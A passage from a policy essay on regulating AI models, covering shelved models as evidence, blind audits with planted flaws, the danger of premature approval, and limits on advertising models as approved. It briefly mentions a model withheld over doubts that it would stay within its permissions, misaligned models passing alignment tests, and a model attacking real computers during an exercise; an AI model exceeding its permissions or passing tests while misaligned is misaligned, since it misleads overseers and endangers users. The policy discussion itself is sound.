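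Near misses are weaker evidence because the public can't see what the withheld model would have done. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions, according to IT之家. The decision shows that testing can change a company's plans, but a company that shelved a harmless model would look equally responsible. A regulator that blocked a model would face the same problem unless it published what the model had done in tests and let other researchers repeat them.

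A regulator could build a record faster through blind audits with planted flaws. It could publish how many of the flaws its staff found and how often they raised false alarms. This would be better evidence of skill than Kelsey's refusal of thalidomide, because a regulator that was simply reluctant to approve anything would raise many false alarms.

### The danger of approving too early

A regulator that announced approvals before it had any such record could make people less safe. Suppose a model would make 100 harmful mistakes and its users, who don't fully trust it, catch 90 of them, so ten do damage. A regulator then requires changes that cut the mistakes to 80 and approves the model. If users relax and catch only half, 40 mistakes do damage, four times as many as before. With users catching only half, the changes would have to cut mistakes by 80% to leave them no worse off.

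These numbers are invented. Some people already trust AI models too much, so approval might not change how carefully they check. But many Americans think FDA approval means much more than it does, and they would probably misread an AI approval in the same way. Businesses might also give an approved model access to email, money or software that they would otherwise withhold. Yet approval could be very weak evidence that a model is aligned, because most misaligned models might pass the test too.

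The current framework could cause a version of this mistake even though it approves nothing. A developer might truthfully advertise that the government had tested its model before release. To avoid the mistake, customers would have to know that the tests concerned hacking and that neither a high nor a low score would show whether the model was aligned.

It would also be dangerous to give a regulator no power until there is a reliable alignment test. If a model attacks real computers during an exercise, the regulator can have good grounds to block it long before it can certify that another model would never do the same. Congress could therefore let the regulator refuse models first and add a public seal of approval later. Until then, a model being on the market would mean only that the regulator had found no sufficient reason to stop it, much as a drug being on sale in 1960 might only have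 meant that the FDA had not objected in time. To keep developers from using this to promote their models, the law could forbid them to describe such a model as "approved" or "certified safe".
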